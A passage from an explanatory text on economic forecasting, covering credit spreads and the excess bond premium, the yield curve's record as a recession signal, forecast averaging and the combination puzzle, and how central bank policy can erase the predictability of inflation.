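Stock and Watson reviewed the evidence in *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (2003) and tested dozens of indicators, mostly asset prices, using data from seven rich countries between 1959 and 1999. Some asset prices predicted output or inflation in some countries at some times, but an indicator that did well in one period was hardly more likely than the others to do well in the next. In the United States, adding the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates to an autoregression for output growth roughly halved its squared error between 1971 and 1984, but more than doubled it from 1985 to 1999.

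Credit spreads have a better recent record. In *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations* (2012), Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek built a new spread from the prices of thousands of individual corporate bonds, starting in 1973. They then split it in two:

credit spread = compensation for expected defaults + excess bond premium

The first part depends on how likely each company is to go bankrupt, given its debts and the behavior of its shares. The second, the excess bond premium, is the extra return investors demand beyond that. If a company's bonds yield 3 percentage points more than government bonds and its likelihood of default accounts for 1.8 of those points, the excess bond premium is 1.2 points.

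Most of the spread's power to predict economic activity came from the premium. This is a little surprising, because a risk premium usually makes it harder to infer a forecast from a price. Here the premium seems to measure how willing investors are to lend. When it jumps, companies find it harder to borrow, so they invest less and cut jobs.

Gilchrist and Zakrajšek mainly fitted their model to past data, a kind of evidence that has often misled people about share returns. In a later, stricter test, *Credit Spreads as Predictors of Real-Time Economic Activity* (2013), they worked with Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright to forecast several measures of economic activity using only data available at the time. The forecasts beat an autoregression at horizons of up to a year, and almost all of the gain came from credit spreads. However, the test period included 2008, when a credit crisis caused the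 recession. Before a recession with some other cause, such as a virus, spreads might well not widen.

The best-known predictor is the yield curve, usually measured as the yield on 10-year Treasury bonds minus the yield on three-month bills. This difference is normally positive. When it turns negative, economists say the curve has inverted.

If we ignore risk, the 10-year yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the next ten years. Suppose the short-term rate is 5% this year and investors expect it to be 3% for the following nine. The 10-year yield is then:

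(1 × 5 + 9 × 3) ÷ 10 = 3.2%

The yield curve is inverted by 1.8 points. Central banks usually cut interest rates in recessions, so an inversion often means that investors expect a recession. Investors normally want a premium for holding long-term bonds, which pushes the 10-year yield up. When that premium is small, as it was for much of the 2010s, the curve inverts more easily.

Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin compared many financial indicators in *Predicting U.S. Recessions* (1998). Share prices helped predict recessions up to three quarters ahead, but beyond one quarter the yield curve was the best single indicator. In *Forecasting Recessions* (2009), Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams found that a simple model based on the yield curve predicted recessions a few quarters ahead better than the SPF panel did. They concluded that the panelists had given the curve too little weight.

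By 2020, the yield curve had inverted before each of the last eight US recessions, with one clear false alarm in the mid-1960s. The last of these successes was luck, since bond traders in 2019 can't have known about the pandemic.

Then the curve inverted in late 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years. In the spring of 2023, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's model, which uses only the yield curve, put the chance of a recession a year later at about 70%. Forecasters took the signal into account this time, and the SPF panel thought the odds of a recession were about even. No recession came, but unemployment rose from 3.5% in early 2023 to an average of 4.3% in 2025. Someone who used the inversion only to predict a modest rise in unemployment would have been right, though rather early.

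Bond investors may have been largely right. They expected short-term interest rates to fall, and rates did fall from September 2024. But the Fed cut them mainly because inflation had come down. The yield curve in the example is the same whether investors expect 3% because of a recession or because of lower inflation. In most earlier episodes the recession and the rate cuts came together, so there was no need to distinguish between them.

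With the false alarm, the record is eight successes out of ten signals, or seven if we leave out 2020. That is still better than most indicators' records, but the sample is too small to tell whether the next inversion deserves a probability of 50% or 80%.

### Averaging forecasts

The oldest example of forecast averaging comes from air travel, not finance. In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger compared two statistical forecasts of the miles that airline passengers flew in each month of 1953. Liu and Vasnev report that the two forecasts had average squared errors of 196 and 188, while their simple average had 150. In February, for example, one forecast was 6 too low and the other 10 too high, so the average was only 2 too high. In March both were far too low, so averaging hardly helped.

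David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou tried the same thing on share returns in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction* (2010). They ran a separate regression on each of 15 standard predictors and averaged the forecasts. From 1965 to 2005 the average had an out-of-sample R² of 3.6% for quarterly returns, higher than any of the 15 alone. For forecasts from 1976 onwards, the R² was only about 1.2%. By contrast, Welch and Goyal's single regression on nearly all of their predictors did far worse than the historical average.

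Averaging the forecasts of 15 one-variable regressions uses much the same information as a single regression on all 15 variables, but far more cautiously. If one predictor behaves erratically and its regression forecasts a return 15 points above normal, while the other 14 forecast a normal return, the average is 1 point above normal. The single regression doesn't limit a predictor's influence in this way. It can also give large, offsetting coefficients to predictors that have moved together in the past, and when they stop moving together, the forecast can be wildly wrong.

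Averaging forecasts works on official statistics for the same reason. Stock and Watson found that individual indicators were unreliable, but averages of the forecasts based on them beat autoregressions fairly consistently. If each indicator predicts well for a decade and then fails, and they don't all fail at once, the average always includes some that still work.

Eva and Winkler found that an economist whose earlier forecast was above the consensus tends to be too high again. Adjusting for this would have lowered individual economists' squared errors by 1% for unemployment, 6% for GDP growth and 7% for the 10-year Treasury yield. The gains are small, but this was the only pattern they tested that helped for every variable. Forecasters may want to stand out because an economist who agrees with everyone else gets little attention for being right.

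It seems wasteful to give a good forecaster the same weight as a bad one. With two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the first is:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the correlation is 0.9, which is typical of professional forecasters, and σ₁ is 1. If the second forecaster's errors are 10% larger than the first's, w is 0.96, so the first should get nearly all the weight. If they are 5% smaller, w is 0.25. Telling these two cases apart would take decades of quarterly forecasts. Finding the best weights would also gain little. In the first case, they give a squared error only about 5% below that of equal weights.

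Estimating the weights from past data therefore often produces worse forecasts than taking a simple average. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, though the example helps explain it.

Changes over time make any estimated correction riskier. Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasters whose errors were persistent for 60 periods and then suddenly stopped being persistent. After the change, adding back half of the last error raised the squared error of the average forecast by 11%. Adding back a share estimated from past errors raised it by 21%, because the estimate was slow to adjust. Over all 120 periods, however, adding back part of the last error lowered the squared error by more than a quarter, so a researcher who tested only the full sample would have recommended both corrections.

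Cautious forecasts of share returns stay close to the historical average because returns have almost no persistence, but this approach does not carry over to unemployment. A cautious unemployment forecast stays close to the latest rate. If the rate is 4% and its long-run average is 5.7%, moving next month's forecast halfway towards the average gives 4.85%, which is implausibly high. Averaging different forecasts also can't remove an error they all share, so it would have helped very little in 2008 or 2020.

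### Can a central bank do what traders do?

A central bank that acts on a forecast of rising inflation can make the forecast wrong, much as traders do with a forecast of a rising share price. Suppose that next year's change in inflation has a part that the central bank can foresee and a part that nobody can, and that the bank offsets a fraction θ of the foreseeable part:

change in inflation = (1 − θ) × foreseeable part + unforeseeable part

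If the two parts vary equally, the share of the variation that a forecaster can explain is:

| Fraction offset by the central bank | R² of the best forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 4% |
| 1 | 0% |

At the bottom of the table, the indicators that the bank relies on no longer have any correlation with inflation, because the bank has acted on everything it learned from them. A researcher would be seriously mistaken to conclude from this that the bank should stop looking at them. Similarly, in a house with a perfect thermostat, the outdoor temperature doesn't predict the indoor temperature, but it does predict the fuel bill.

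The US record fits this to some extent. In *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* (2006), Antonello D'Agostino, Domenico Giannone and Paolo Surico tested three statistical methods on 131 monthly series and also assessed forecasts by the Fed's staff and the SPF panel. They found that all of these had lost much of their advantage over naïve forecasts of inflation and economic activity since the mid-1980s. The timing suggests a link to monetary policy, because the Fed had become much tougher on inflation a few years earlier. Stock and Watson's finding that the trend in inflation became steadier is consistent with that link.

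But the economy became calmer in other ways at about the same time, and there are several rival explanations. One is luck, in that the oil shocks and other disturbances of the 1970s may have stopped. Smaller shocks alone can't explain the result, though, because halving every shock would halve the errors of both good and naïve forecasts and leave the ratio between them unchanged.

Luck can be the explanation only if the shocks with lasting, predictable effects shrank more than the random noise in the data. Suppose that predictable movements account for four-fifths of the variation in a series. If their variance falls by three-quarters and the noise stays the same, they account for only half, and the R² of the best forecast drops from 80% to 50% without any change in policy.

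Companies may also have become better at managing their inventories, which would have removed some of the drawn-out swings in production. The comparison period, 1985 to 2006, was also short and included only two US recessions, both mild, so there were few large movements to predict. The forecasting models were also fitted partly to data from before the change.

The thermostat analogy suggests a way to separate these explanations. If the Fed was offsetting what it foresaw, then indicators that stopped predicting inflation should have continued to predict the Fed's interest rate. If the predictable shocks had gone away, the Fed would have had less to respond to, and the indicators should have lost much of their ability to predict both inflation and the interest rate.

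The central bank is, at best, much less effective at removing predictable changes in unemployment than traders are at removing predictable changes in asset prices. Stark's tests begin in 1985, after most of the fall in predictability, yet the SPF panel's year-ahead unemployment forecasts still had an RMSE 23% lower than that of a no-change forecast. The panel could not have beaten the no-change forecast if the Fed had offset every foreseeable change in unemployment.

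One reason is that a trader can move a price in seconds, but a change in interest rates usually takes a year or more to have its full effect on hiring, so the Fed can't do much about a rise in unemployment that it foresees two quarters ahead. It also can't always do enough. By the end of 2008 it had cut its interest rate almost to zero, and unemployment was still climbing.

The Fed also doesn't want to offset every change in unemployment it foresees. A trader can profit from a predictable price change in either direction, but the Fed welcomes an expected fall in unemployment from 8% to 7% over a year and doesn't try to prevent it. In 2022 it was even prepared to accept higher unemployment to bring inflation down. Recoveries should therefore stay predictable, apart from their speed.

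Governments can also make forecasts wrong by changing policy. CBO's projections assume that tax and spending laws stay as they are. In July 2020 it predicted a slow recovery, and Congress then passed about $900 billion of further relief in December and $1.9 trillion in March 2021. Those laws probably caused part of CBO's error for 2021. The forecast was a poor prediction of what would happen, but it may have been quite good as a warning of what might happen without more relief. Nobody can check, because Congress did pass more relief.
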